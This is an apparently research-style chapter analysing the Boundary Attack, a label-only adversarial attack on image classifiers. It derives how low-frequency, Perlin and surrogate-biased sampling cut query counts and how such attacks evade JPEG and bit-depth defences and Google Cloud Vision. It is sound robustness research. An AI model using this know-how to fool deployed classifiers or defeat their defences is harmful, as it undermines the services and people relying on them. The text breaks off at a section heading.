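# Biased and prior-guided sampling in the Boundary Attack on image classifiers

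## How the Boundary Attack samples, and when a biased sample saves queries

The Boundary Attack fools an image classifier using only the label the classifier gives each image. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced it in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* as the first effective attack of this kind on deep networks and natural photographs. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves in small random steps towards the image the attacker wants to corrupt, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong. Most steps fail, and each failure uses up a query to the classifier. Later authors kept this procedure but biased the random draw towards smooth patterns (built from cosine waves or from a texture generator called Perlin noise), particular regions of the image, or directions taken from another classifier. Whether such a bias saves queries depends on how the favoured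 directions lie relative to the classifier's decision boundary, and a short calculation gives the size of the saving.

### Adversarial examples and the label-only setting

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list. The list has 1,000 entries for ImageNet, the collection of photographs that most of the experiments use. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so it is a point in a space of d = 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more per label, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. An adversarial example is an image very close to a correctly classified one but on the wrong side of a boundary. In Brendel and colleagues' example, the network VGG-19 correctly labels a picture of a tiger cat, but labels it a bus after a slight, specific change to the pixels.

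Closeness to the original image is usually measured by the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared changes to all d values, or by the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared ℓ2 distance divided by d. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, count an attack as successful once the MSE drops below 0.001, which is an ℓ2 distance of 12.27 on their 224 by 224 pixel images. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, use an ℓ2 threshold of 25.89 on 299 by 299 pixel images, which is an MSE of 0.0025, or two and a half times the limit Guo et al. set.

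An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it may only have to turn an Egyptian cat into a Persian cat, as Brunner and colleagues remark. A targeted attack must produce one label chosen in advance, which is harder, especially when there are many labels. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) picked a random target label for each of 5,000 images, took a direction from a random image of some other class, and searched along that direction for the target. The search found it 21% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, 3.6% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on ImageNet.

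Attacks also differ in what the attacker can observe. An attacker with full access to a network can compute gradients, which show directly how to change the pixels. An attacker who sees confidence scores can estimate the gradients from small trial changes. In a decision-based, or hard-label, attack, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, argue that this setting is worth studying because cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often return nothing else. Effort is measured in queries, each of which sends one image to the attacked classifier and receives one label back. Brunner and colleagues use a limit of 15,000 queries per image. Yuan and colleagues, eight years later, test limits from 500 to 5,000.

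Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image. A sky that darkens slowly towards the top is low-frequency, while gravel is high-frequency. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) writes an image exactly as a sum of cosine waves from coarse to fine, with as many waves as there are pixel values. JPEG compression works because natural images carry most of their content in the coarse waves, and Guo and colleagues build their attack on the same fact. Independent random noise in every pixel instead spreads its energy evenly over all the waves. Keeping only the coarsest eighth of the frequencies along each image axis (a frequency ratio r of 1/8) leaves 1/64 of the waves, and so only 1/64 of the energy of such noise.

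### One iteration of the walk

The walk needs a starting point with the wrong label. For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel uniformly at random and try again if the result gets the right label. For a targeted attack, any image that the classifier assigns to the target class can serve as the starting point. Brunner and colleagues take the nearest such image they can find, then locate the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between it and the original, which usually takes fewer than ten queries.

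Let x be the original image, z the current image and D the distance between them. The source direction points from z to x. The step sizes δ, for the sideways move, and ε, for the move inwards, are fractions of D.

1. The attack draws an independent Gaussian number for each of the d pixel values.
2. It removes from this vector the component along the source direction, so that the rest points sideways.
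3. It rescales the vector to length δD and adds it to z.
4. A straight sideways move increases the distance from x a little, by a factor of √(1 + δ²), so the attack pulls the point back onto the sphere of radius D around x. Steps 1 to 4 make up the orthogonal step.
5. It moves the point towards x by εD. This is the source step.
6. It queries the classifier. If the label is still wrong (or still the target label), the point becomes the new current image. Otherwise the attack discards it and draws again from the old one.

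Brendel and colleagues clip pixels to their legal range. They query the model after the orthogonal step and, if that passes, again after the source step. Guo and colleagues count two queries per iteration for the original attack and drop the intermediate one in their own version.

The attack uses the intermediate query to tune its step sizes. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the step, Brendel and colleagues expect about half of the orthogonal steps to keep the wrong label. The attack shortens δ when far fewer do and lengthens it when the share is near or above half. It adjusts ε the same way, based on how often the source steps succeed, and the walk has converged when ε shrinks to zero. Brunner and colleagues found these success statistics too noisy below 15,000 queries, so they shrink both steps as consecutive failures accumulate and reset them after a success or 50 failures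 in a row.

The walk stays in the misclassified region, so the attacker can stop at any time and have a misclassified image. Early on, though, that image may look like random noise or like a photograph of the target class. Success therefore means getting within some small distance of the original, and a query count is meaningless without the distance reached. In one targeted example from Brendel and colleagues, the attack produced an image after about 10,000 queries that people clearly see as a cat but the network still labels a Dalmatian. The untargeted attack on ResNet-50 took 1.2 million predictions on average. DeepFool, which uses gradients, needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations for the same task.

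Brendel and colleagues describe the attack as rejection sampling, which draws candidates from a proposal distribution and discards those that fail the test. They were surprised that a plain Gaussian worked so well, and suggested that one might learn a better distribution for a given model or condition it on recent successes and failures. Brunner and colleagues took up the first suggestion and recast the attack as a sampling framework in which only the distribution in step 1 needs to change. The attack still tests every candidate on the real classifier, so a mistaken prior wastes queries but cannot make the attack accept an image that is still classified correctly.

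### What an unbiased proposal costs

The plain Gaussian is expensive because of the number of dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a flat boundary, noise in a random direction must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation before it changes the label. For d = 268,203 that is a factor of 518. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tried it out on ResNet-50. They took ImageNet images for which a gradient attack had found an adversarial perturbation and added 2,000 random perturbations to each, up to ten times as large as the adversarial one. Only 2.5% of the images ever changed label. (A perfectly flat boundary would have made even that figure practically zero, so either the boundary bends towards those few images or the gradient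 attack had missed a much smaller perturbation.)

The Boundary Attack avoids this by starting from an image that is far from the original and already adversarial. Dilution still affects each sideways step, but its effect on the number of queries is easy to compute if the boundary is flat near the current image. The acceptance formula, query estimates and gain formula below follow from the geometry of steps 1 to 6 and do not come from the cited papers, except where a source is given.

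Let the current image lie on the boundary, at distance D from the original image, and let n be the boundary normal, the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary that points to the misclassified side. Let θ be the angle between n and the line from the original image to the current one. On a flat boundary, the smallest possible perturbation is the perpendicular distance D cos θ, so θ also determines how much smaller the perturbation can get. The current perturbation is 11.5 times the smallest one at θ = 85° and twice the smallest at 60°.

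A candidate differs from the current image in two ways. It has moved by about δD along the proposal u, a unit vector at right angles to the source direction. It has also moved back towards the original by about (ε + δ²/2)D, where ε comes from the source step and δ²/2 from the return to the sphere. Moving along u takes the point deeper into the misclassified side by δD⟨u,n⟩, where ⟨u,n⟩ is the component of u along the normal. Moving back towards the original gives up (ε + δ²/2)D cos θ. The candidate keeps its wrong label if the gain in depth exceeds the loss:

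δ⟨u,n⟩ > (ε + δ²/2) cos θ.

How large is ⟨u,n⟩ for a random u? The squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, and by symmetry each of the d components gets an equal share on average, 1/d. The part of n that lies at right angles to the source direction has length sin θ. So ⟨u,n⟩ is very nearly a normal random variable with mean zero and standard deviation sin θ/√d. Dividing the threshold by this number gives the threshold in standard deviations,

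t = √d · (ε/δ + δ/2) · cot θ,

and the share of candidates that pass is Φ(−t), the area of the normal bell curve beyond t standard deviations.

Brunner and colleagues use step sizes δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.002 on images with d = 268,203. At θ = 85°, the component along the normal must then exceed 0.0057. Its standard deviation is 0.0019, so t is 2.9 and about 0.2% of the candidates pass, roughly one in 600. If a prior made the typical component four times as large, the threshold would fall to 0.74 standard deviations and about 23% would pass.

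The formula also helps explain why the choice of step sizes matters in practice. According to Brunner and colleagues, the original code suggests 0.01 for both step sizes, but they changed the values because the attack then got stuck less often. The threshold depends on the sum ε/δ + δ/2, which is 1.005 for the suggested values and 0.065 for theirs. At 85°, the suggested values would put the threshold at 45 standard deviations, where nothing passes until the attack has adjusted the step sizes. The expected 50% success rate for orthogonal steps also holds only for very short steps. With δ = 0.05 and no source step, the return to the sphere alone lowers the rate to 13%.

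Since an attacker can tune the step sizes, the acceptance rate at one fixed setting is a poor measure of how much a prior helps. A longer source step makes more progress when it succeeds but succeeds less often. For a given ε, the threshold is lowest at δ = √(2ε). With that choice, the average progress per query, ε times the share of candidates that pass, is greatest when about 12% pass. If a prior enlarges the typical component along the normal by a factor G, the best-tuned walk shortens the distance by a fraction of about 0.083 · G² · tan²θ / d per query. The table compares fixed and tuned step sizes at θ = 85° and d = 268,203, with one query per candidate.

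| Step sizes | Gain G | Candidates that pass | Distance lost per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.05, ε = 0.002 | 1 | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| δ = 0.05, ε = 0.002 | 2 | 7% | 1.4% |
| δ = 0.05, ε = 0.002 | 4 | 23% | 4.6% |
| tuned: δ = 0.026, ε = 0.00034 | 1 | 12% | 0.4% |
| tuned: δ = 0.053, ε = 0.0014 | 2 | 12% | 1.6% |
| tuned: δ = 0.105, ε = 0.0055 | 4 | 12% | 6.5% |

At the fixed steps, the improvement from a gain of 4 appears to be about 140-fold. When each attack uses the steps that suit it, the improvement is 16-fold, which is G². Any experiment that gives a biased and an unbiased attack the same steps can distort the comparison in this way, in favor of whichever attack the steps suit better. The values δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.002 are close to the best choice for a gain of 2, which puts the unbiased walk at a disadvantage at this angle. Shrinking the steps after failures reduces this disadvantage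 but cannot remove it if both steps shrink in proportion, because ε/δ then stays at 0.04 and at most 3.5% of unbiased candidates can pass.

Summing the best progress over a whole walk gives a total of about 1.7 · d/G² queries to come within a factor of two of the smallest perturbation, and about 10.6 · d/G² to come within 10% of it. The starting distance hardly matters, since the walk is fast while θ is near 90°. For the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, the usual input of ResNet-50, an unbiased walk would need some 1.6 million queries to get within 10%, which is of the same order as the 1.2 million that Brendel and colleagues measured. I would not read more into the agreement, because the estimate assumes perfect tuning, which makes it too low, and places every current image exactly on the boundary, which makes it too high. An accepted candidate usually lands a little inside the boundary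 and so gives the next one some slack. This slack changes the constants but not the dependence on d/G².

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) similarly estimates that the attack may need hundreds of thousands of updates in practice, and attributes this to brute-force rejection sampling. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) adds that a random walk has no guarantee of convergence. Xu and colleagues criticize the walk for not using information from past queries. This criticism also applies to biased versions, unless the bias draws on the attack's history.

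### The sampling gain

The factor G deserves a general definition, since every prior in the chapters that follow acts through it. Let v be a random proposal from any distribution, scaled so that its average squared length is 1, and let Σ be its second-moment matrix, the average of vvᵀ. Σ then has trace 1, meaning that its diagonal entries add up to 1. The average squared component of v along n is nᵀΣn. For unbiased proposals Σ is the identity matrix divided by d, and the average is 1/d. The sampling gain G is the ratio of the typical components, so

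G² = d · nᵀΣn.

Strictly, n here is the normal with its component along the source direction removed and its length rescaled to 1, because step 2 removes that component from every proposal. At 85° the correction is negligible. If the proposals are symmetric and roughly Gaussian along n, the acceptance formula still holds with t replaced by t/G.

The closest published precedent is *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020), an attack that estimates the normal to the boundary instead of walking along it. *GeoDA* also assumes a flat boundary, draws perturbations from a Gaussian with covariance Σ, and encodes prior knowledge in Σ.

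The average of G² over all possible normals is exactly 1 for any Σ, so no distribution is better than the plain Gaussian in general. A prior's gains for some normals are offset by losses for others, and it is useful only because the normals of real classifiers lie more often where the prior concentrates its proposals.

Suppose first that the attacker draws proposals only from a subspace of k dimensions, for example the span of the coarsest cosine waves, and let ρ² be the share of the normal's squared length that lies in this subspace. Then Σ is the projection onto the subspace divided by k, and

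G = ρ√(d/k).

The restriction helps only if ρ² > k/d, meaning that the subspace contains a larger fraction of the normal's squared length than of the dimensions. With k = d/64, the subspace must contain more than 1.6% of the squared length to help, and 25% for a gain of 4. The maximum gain is 8, when the subspace contains the whole normal.

Reducing the number of dimensions therefore gains nothing by itself. A random subspace holds a share k/d of the normal on average, so its gain is 1. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) make the related point that a subspace is useful to an attacker to the extent that the classifier's gradient has a substantial projection onto it. Their first lemma shows that the length of this projection almost never falls much below √(k/d) for a random subspace. They also show that if the classifier's gradients cluster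 in a few directions, a subspace fitted to them can do far better with few dimensions.

Sampling only within a subspace has a second drawback, which does not show at the start of the walk. The original image may be close to the boundary in the full space but further from it within the subspace. On a flat boundary, the smallest perturbation inside the subspace is 1/ρ times the smallest one overall. With k = d/64 and ρ² = 25%, the subspace gives an initial gain of 4, but the final perturbation is about twice as large as necessary, and the gain disappears as the walk nears this lower limit. For a random subspace of the same size, the limit is eight times the smallest perturbation overall, consistent with the factor √(d/m) that Fawzi and colleagues prove for random subspaces of m dimensions. A distribution that favours the subspace but keeps some weight outside it has no such limit.

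Now consider a mask, which multiplies the random number at pixel value i by a weight mᵢ. The matrix Σ is then diagonal, with entries proportional to mᵢ², and

G² = d · Σᵢ mᵢ²nᵢ² / Σᵢ mᵢ²,

where Σᵢ means a sum over all pixel values. This is a weighted average of d·nᵢ², a quantity whose plain average is 1. The mask helps exactly when mᵢ² and nᵢ² correlate positively across the image, in other words when it turns up the noise where the classifier is most sensitive. If a mask keeps a quarter of the pixels and these hold half of the normal's squared length, G² is 2, and with tuned steps the attack needs half as many queries. Brunner and colleagues compute their mask from the difference between the current and the original image. Their reason for doing so is that changes in regions where the images already agree will have to be undone later, and that is a different consideration from sensitivity,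 so the gain formula covers only part of what such a mask may achieve.

A surrogate model shifts the mean of the sampling distribution. The attacker computes a gradient on their own classifier, removes the component along the source direction, scales the rest to a unit vector g, and mixes it with the random unit vector η. Brunner and colleagues use the proposal (1 − w)η + wg, with the weight w at 0.5 or below. At w = 0.5 the two parts have equal length. If c is the cosine of the angle between g and the true normal, the ratio of the surrogate's contribution along the normal to the random part's is typically c to 1/√d. For d = 268,203, the random part typically contributes 0.0019. A surrogate with c = 0.01 contributes 0.01, about five times as much, even though its gradient is 89.4° from the true normal and would ordinarily be considered useless.

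After rescaling to unit length the gain is

G² = [(1 − w)² + w²dc²] / [(1 − w)² + w²],

which comes to 13.9, or G = 3.7, in this example. The break-even point does not depend on w: the shift raises G above 1 whenever c exceeds 1/√d in size. Here, however, the gain alone no longer determines how many candidates pass, because the sign of c matters. At θ = 85° and the fixed steps from before, c = 0.01 lets about 85% of the candidates through, far more than the 21% or so that a symmetric distribution with the same gain would manage. With c = −0.01 practically none pass. With c = 0 the surrogate merely takes up half of the proposal's squared length, and the share that passes falls from 0.16% to about 0.002%; tuned steps would reduce that damage to a doubling of the queries.

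The surrogate prior of Rahmati and colleagues does not depend on the sign of g. They stretch the sampling distribution along g in both directions, which suits an attack that can use the result of every query, whether or not it succeeds. A walk that benefits only from successes gains more from a bias in one direction, provided that direction is correct.

### Where curvature breaks the calculation

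Rahmati and colleagues describe the decision boundaries of deep networks as having a small but non-zero curvature near natural images. For a single random direction, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 5d times the smallest perturbation, which is more than a million times for a 299 by 299 image. For a random subspace of d/64 dimensions, about 320 times is enough. These conditions are sufficient, and Fawzi and colleagues found that their estimates very closely matched the behaviour of the trained networks they tested.

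The walk takes short steps and can tolerate much more bending. Let κ be the curvature of the boundary (one divided by its radius), averaged over the directions in which the proposals point, and count it as positive where the misclassified region is a hollow that closes around the current image. A sideways step of length δD then loses an extra κδ²D²/2 in depth, and the condition for passing becomes

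δ⟨u,n⟩ > (ε + δ²/2) cos θ + κDδ²/2.

With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.002 and θ = 85°, the extra term equals the old threshold when the radius of curvature is 4.4 times the current distance D. The acceptance rate for unbiased proposals then drops from one in 600 to about one in 500 million, while a symmetric prior with a gain of 4 still has 7% of its proposals accepted. Shorter steps help because the new term shrinks with the square of δ, which is why the tuning rule of Brendel and colleagues uses the orthogonal steps to check for a curved boundary. Even with the best step sizes, curvature multiplies the number of queries by 1 + κD/cos θ, a factor of 3.6 in this example. The walk gets easier where the boundary curves the other way, around the original image.

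The multiplier doesn't distort a comparison of priors if κ is the same for all of them, but κ can differ because it is an average over the proposals. An unbiased draw averages the bending over all d dimensions, most of which may be almost flat, while a prior concentrates on a few directions where the classifier is sensitive and where its boundary may also curve more. If the boundary does curve more there, the saving is smaller than G² by the ratio of the two multipliers. The flat formula can also fail near a corner where three labels meet, because no single normal describes the boundary there. Brunner and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial regions are often cone-shaped, which suggests that narrowing hollows and corners are common along the walk.

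## Low-frequency cosine patterns: the attack of Guo, Frank and Weinberger

Guo and colleagues bias the Boundary Attack towards smooth changes by drawing each sideways move from only the lowest-frequency cosine waves. They keep the geometry of the walk the same. They expected adversarial directions to be denser among these waves than among all possible image changes, so that more candidates would be adversarial. The attack needs fewer queries, but a good part of the published reduction comes from Guo and colleagues also changing the step size, the number of queries per iteration and how they set the frequency limit.

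### From cosine coefficients to pixels

Take one colour channel of an image as a square of L × L brightness values X, with L = 224 for ResNet-50. Its DCT is a square of L × L coefficients V, and each coefficient gives the amount of one cosine wave in the channel:

V(j₁, j₂) = a(j₁) a(j₂) Σ X(i₁, i₂) cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/L] cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/L].

The sum runs over all pixel positions (i₁, i₂), counted from 0. The factor a(j) is √(1/L) for j = 0 and √(2/L) otherwise. The indices j₁ and j₂ count half-waves along the two axes, so (0, 0) is a uniform shade and (27, 0) fits 27 half-waves, each about eight pixels wide, along one axis. The inverse DCT adds the waves up again:

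X(i₁, i₂) = Σ a(j₁) a(j₂) V(j₁, j₂) cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/L] cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/L],

where the sum now runs over all (j₁, j₂). Because of the factors a(j), the transform preserves ℓ2 distances in both directions.

Making a low-frequency proposal takes three operations:

1. For each colour channel, draw an independent Gaussian number for every coefficient whose indices are both below rL.
2. Set all other coefficients to zero.
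3. Apply the inverse DCT, which turns the coefficients into a pattern of pixels.

The pattern replaces the pixel noise at the start of the orthogonal step. With r = 1 it would have the same distribution as pixel noise, because the transform only rotates the space and Gaussian noise is the same in every direction. All of the bias therefore comes from setting the high-frequency coefficients to zero. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 dimensions, and r = 1/8 keeps 3 × 28 × 28 = 2,352 of them, or 1.6%. Later attacks such as *QEBA* (2020), which estimates the boundary's direction, sample from the same kind of subspace.

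### The random-noise test

Guo and colleagues first tested, without running a walk, whether coarse noise fools a classifier more often than pixel noise does. They added random noise to 1,000 ImageNet images, using several noise sizes and several values of the frequency ratio r, and recorded how often ResNet-50 changed its label. Coarse noise succeeded far more often than pixel noise of the same size. The full space did worst, and a ratio of about 1/8 had the largest area under its curve of success rate against MSE.

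Guo and colleagues explain the optimum as a compromise. If r is too large, adversarial directions make up too small a fraction of the space for a random draw to hit one, and if it is too small, the space contains no adversarial direction for some images. The results of a gradient-based attack they restricted to the same waves fit this explanation. It fooled ResNet-50 on every image at r = 1/8 but on only 56% at r = 1/32.

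On a flat boundary, the test measures the sampling gain almost directly. The general formula for a subspace, G = ρ√(d/k), becomes G = ρ/r, where ρ² is the share of the normal's squared length that the retained waves contain. Halving r raises the gain if the narrower band keeps more than a quarter of the squared length in the wider one. An optimum near r = 1/8 suggests that, on average, this condition holds down to about 1/8 and fails below it.

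The figure may not apply directly to the attack. This test adds noise to the original image, whereas the walk depends on the normals at images far from the original. The optimum is also an average, and Guo and colleagues recommend tuning r for each data set or even each image.

### What else changes in the walk

Guo and colleagues fix δ at 0.2 for coarse noise, twenty times the usual starting value, whereas Brendel and colleagues adapt it. They report only that a large fixed step worked better. With δ fixed, the attack does not need the intermediate query. The source step still starts at ε = 0.01 and adapts to the success rate.

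The geometry of the walk suggests one reason why a large δ helps. The difference between the starting image and the original contains waves of every frequency, so the walk has to remove the fine ones even though its proposals contain only coarse ones. Each accepted orthogonal step adds coarse content and then shrinks everything back to the sphere, which reduces the fine part relative to the whole by a factor of √(1 + δ²). At δ = 0.2 this is 2% per accepted step, and the fine part halves every 35 steps. At δ = 0.01 halving it would take about 14,000 accepted steps, more than the whole attack can make.

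The attack chooses r with Hyperband, a bandit method, which divides a limited budget among competing options and shifts it towards those that do well. For each image, the attack starts four runs in parallel, with r = 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. It drops the two less successful runs after 500 iterations and the worse of the remaining two after another 500. The last run continues until the query limit.

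### Why wide bands start fast and then stall

Guo and colleagues also ran the attack with r fixed throughout each run and plotted the average MSE over 1,000 images. With larger r, the average fell quickly for about 2,500 iterations and then stalled. With smaller r, it fell more slowly but kept falling and ended low. This seems odd at first because a narrower band puts the nearest reachable adversarial image further away, so one would expect the narrow bands to stall.

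The fixed δ offers an explanation (the estimate that follows assumes a flat boundary, like those in the previous chapter, and is not in the paper). Once the fine part of the perturbation has gone, the walk takes place entirely within the k dimensions of the band. A sideways step of 0.2D and the return to the sphere together move the candidate back towards the original by 2% of the distance, however short the source step becomes. With the source step near zero and k in place of d, the acceptance formula gives the share of candidates that pass as

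Φ(−0.1 · √k · cot φ),

where φ is the angle θ measured within the band, so that the current perturbation is 1/cos φ times the smallest one the band contains. The last column of the table gives the perturbation size at which only 1% of candidates still pass.

| Frequency ratio r | Dimensions k | Narrowest half-wave | Size at which 1% pass, relative to the smallest in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 1 pixel | 16.7 |
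| 1/4 | 9,408 | 4 pixels | 4.3 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 8 pixels | 2.3 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 16 pixels | 1.4 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 32 pixels | 1.1 |

A run with r = 1/4 therefore stalls at more than four times the smallest perturbation it could reach, while a run with r = 1/32 gets close to its own, larger minimum. An attack that adapted δ would shorten its sideways steps at this point and continue, so the stall may be due more to the fixed step size than to the frequencies.

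The fast start of the wide bands needs a different explanation. Guo and colleagues remark that different images may have adversarial perturbations in different frequency ranges. If so, a wide band suits more images, and a narrow one makes little progress on some of them, which would slow average progress.

Hyperband's success supports this reading. It makes both of its cuts within the first 1,000 iterations, when the wide bands are still ahead on average. If the wide bands led early and stalled late on every image, Hyperband would keep choosing them and stall too. Instead, it starts fast and then progresses steadily. On the images where a wide band later stalls, its progress must therefore already be slow in the first 1,000 iterations.

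### The query counts, and what they count

The main experiment compared the unbiased and low-frequency attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with a limit of 30,000 queries. The unbiased attack needed a median of 4,020 queries to bring the MSE below 0.001, and the low-frequency attack needed 1,128, or 3.6 times fewer. Guo and colleagues also compared average query counts at a smaller distance, a mean ℓ2 of 6.98, chosen to match the published result of Opt-attack, another label-only method. At that distance, the unbiased attack took 14,217 queries, the low-frequency attack took 2,926, or 4.9 times fewer, and Opt-attack took 71,100. These results date from 2018 and 2019 and cover a single network without adversarial training.

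Half of the saving in queries arises because only the unbiased attack makes the intermediate query. Counted in iterations, the median falls from 2,010 for the unbiased attack to 1,128 for the low-frequency attack, a factor of only 1.8. The average falls from about 7,109 to 2,926, a factor of 2.4. An unbiased attack could also drop the intermediate query, since doing so doesn't depend on cosine waves.

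Two queries per iteration may even be an overestimate for the original attack. Brendel and colleagues make the second query only if the orthogonal step passes. If half of these steps pass, an iteration uses 1.5 queries on average, and the median reduction in queries is 2.7-fold. Foolbox, a software library that includes the reference implementation of the Boundary Attack, by default updates the attack's success statistics every ten steps. If the intermediate query serves only those statistics, the unbiased attack needs little more than one query per iteration.

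The number of queries Hyperband uses is harder to determine. Four parallel runs of 500 iterations use 2,000 queries before Hyperband eliminates any run, which is already more than the median of 1,128. If that median includes every query of every run, a typical attack succeeded before any run was eliminated, and the attacker simply made four runs and took the best. If it counts only the winning run, the attack used 4 × 500 + 2 × 500 + 128 = 3,128 queries, and the reduction at the median falls to a factor of 1.3. Measured in iterations, the reduction would become an increase. Guo and colleagues equate 30,000 queries with 30,000 iterations of their attack, which fits the full count better but doesn't prove that they used it.

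Other flaws make the saving look smaller than it is. The medians cover only successful runs. If the unbiased attack missed the limit more often, as its long tail of slow runs suggests, excluding those failures makes its median too low.

The fixed step size is a lesser worry. In an earlier version of the paper, Guo and colleagues also ran the unbiased attack with δ = 0.2. After 4,000 iterations its average MSE was 0.0022, slightly worse than the 0.0018 with δ = 0.01. The low-frequency attack reached 0.0005 in the same number of iterations. This comparison is by iterations, so the extra query per iteration does not affect it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of coarse noise from the effect of choosing r for each image.

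A second attack in the same paper gives a cleaner comparison. Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimates a gradient from the classifier's scores on many randomly perturbed copies of an image. Guo and colleagues replaced its pixel noise with coarse noise at r = 1/2 for every image and left the estimation formula unchanged. The median number of queries for a targeted attack fell from 22,389 to 12,444, a factor of 1.8. This matches the corrected figure for the Boundary Attack, probably by coincidence, because the NES attack used a different r and had access to scores. Still, coarse noise reduced the number of queries here with no change in how they were counted.

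Guo and colleagues claimed an order-of-magnitude saving in queries in the earlier version of their paper, but the abstract of the published version puts it at 2 to 4 times across the attacks they modified. Their discussion of the results still gives the larger figure, stating that the low-frequency attack takes fewer than 3,000 queries to reach the average MSE that the unbiased attack reaches after 30,000. The fivefold saving at matched distance is compatible with this only if the unbiased attack hardly improved between 14,000 and 30,000 queries, or if the two figures average differently. The plot behind the tenfold claim shows the logarithm of the MSE. To reduce queries by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4, a tuned walk on a flat boundary would need a sampling gain of only 1.3 to 1.6, far below the maximum of 8 for r = 1/8.

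### Compressed and coarsened images

Low-frequency noise improved the attack much more when a defence transformed each image before classification. Guo and colleagues tested two such defences, JPEG compression at quality 75 and a reduction of the bit depth to 3, which leaves eight brightness levels per colour channel. They used only images that ResNet-50 still classified correctly after the transformation, so errors caused by the defence itself did not count as successful attacks. The unbiased attack made no progress against either defence. The low-frequency attack reduced the average MSE to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries, without any knowledge of the transformation.

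The earlier version of the paper includes a third defence, total variation minimisation, which smooths an image by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. It also reports results for the unbiased attack with both step sizes. The table shows the average MSE, in thousandths, after 4,000 iterations.

| Defence | Unbiased, δ = 0.01 | Unbiased, δ = 0.2 | Low-frequency, δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
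| None | 1.79 | 2.21 | 0.53 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 19.0 | 8.31 | 0.87 |
| Bit depth of 3 | 19.7 | 8.55 | 1.01 |
| Total variation minimisation | 3.42 | 2.84 | 0.54 |

JPEG shows most clearly why coarse perturbations survive. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, applies a DCT to each block and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size. At quality 75, the usual table for brightness has steps of 5 to 8 for the coarsest waves and 50 to 60 for the finest, because people hardly notice errors in fine detail. Pixel noise with an MSE of 0.001 typically changes each pixel by 8 brightness levels out of 255, and each coefficient in a block by about 8 as well. Where the photograph itself has little fine detail, rounding the finest coefficients to multiples of 50 or more removes these changes.

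At r = 1/8, no half-wave is narrower than 8 pixels, the width of a block. Inside a block, the perturbation is therefore a nearly uniform shift or a gentle slope. Its energy is concentrated in a few low-frequency coefficients, which change by tens of levels, so rounding them to multiples of 5 to 8 makes little difference. A compressor that removed these waves would also remove most of the picture. Guo and colleagues likewise point out that denoising in general has to preserve low frequencies because they carry the content of the image.

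Reducing the bit depth rounds pixel values to eight levels, which adds errors across all frequencies rather than filtering some out. A perturbation at r = 1/8 puts all its energy into 1/64 of the waves, so in those waves its energy relative to the rounding error is 64 times that of pixel noise of equal size.

Rounding also hurts the walk when steps are small, because the walk relies on small moves having small effects. At an MSE of 0.02, roughly where the unbiased attack got stuck, an orthogonal step with δ = 0.01 changes a typical pixel value by a third of a brightness level, while the eight permitted values are 36 brightness levels apart. Fewer than one pixel value in a hundred rounds to a different permitted value, compared with about one in six when δ = 0.2. This is probably why the larger step more than halved the unbiased attack's final MSE against both rounding defences, although it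 did not help on the undefended network. Under JPEG, the low-frequency attack's final MSE was 22 times lower than that of the unbiased attack with δ = 0.01. The larger step accounts for a factor of 2.3 of that, and coarse noise with a well-chosen r accounts for the other factor of 9.6.

Total variation minimisation removes fine detail without rounding, and the unbiased attack kept working against it. The attack's final MSE rose only from 1.79 to 3.42 thousandths, compared with a tenfold rise under JPEG and bit-depth reduction. Rounding therefore appears to matter more than the loss of fine detail in defeating pixel noise, at least at the smoothing strength that Guo and colleagues chose.

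Low-frequency perturbations also get past defences that do not rely on cleaning up the input. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) found the winning defences of a 2017 competition much weaker against them than against unrestricted gradient-based attacks. They suggest that adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, leaves gaps at low frequencies. Restricting the attack to low frequencies stopped helping once they allowed perturbations large enough for the unrestricted attack to succeed.

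Guo and colleagues also tried their attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a ranked list of concepts for each image. They counted an attack as successful if it put a new concept at the top of the list with an MSE of at most 0.001, and ignored the confidence scores. On a photograph originally labelled "dog breed", the low-frequency attack changed the top concept to "close-up", and the perturbation was fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries. The unbiased attack had not found a small enough perturbation after 4,000 iterations, or 8,000 queries.

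## Perlin noise as the sampling distribution

Brunner and colleagues made the walk's sideways moves smooth by drawing them from Perlin noise, a texture generator that Ken Perlin published in 1985 for computer graphics. They chose smooth noise for their entry in a 2018 competition because most of the winning defences in the previous year's competition removed fine noise with denoisers, median filters or random transformations, and coarse patterns should survive such treatment. Guo and colleagues were filtering noise with the cosine transform around the same time, but Brunner and colleagues did not know of that method when they entered the competition, so the two groups arrived at much the same idea independently.

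### How to draw a pattern

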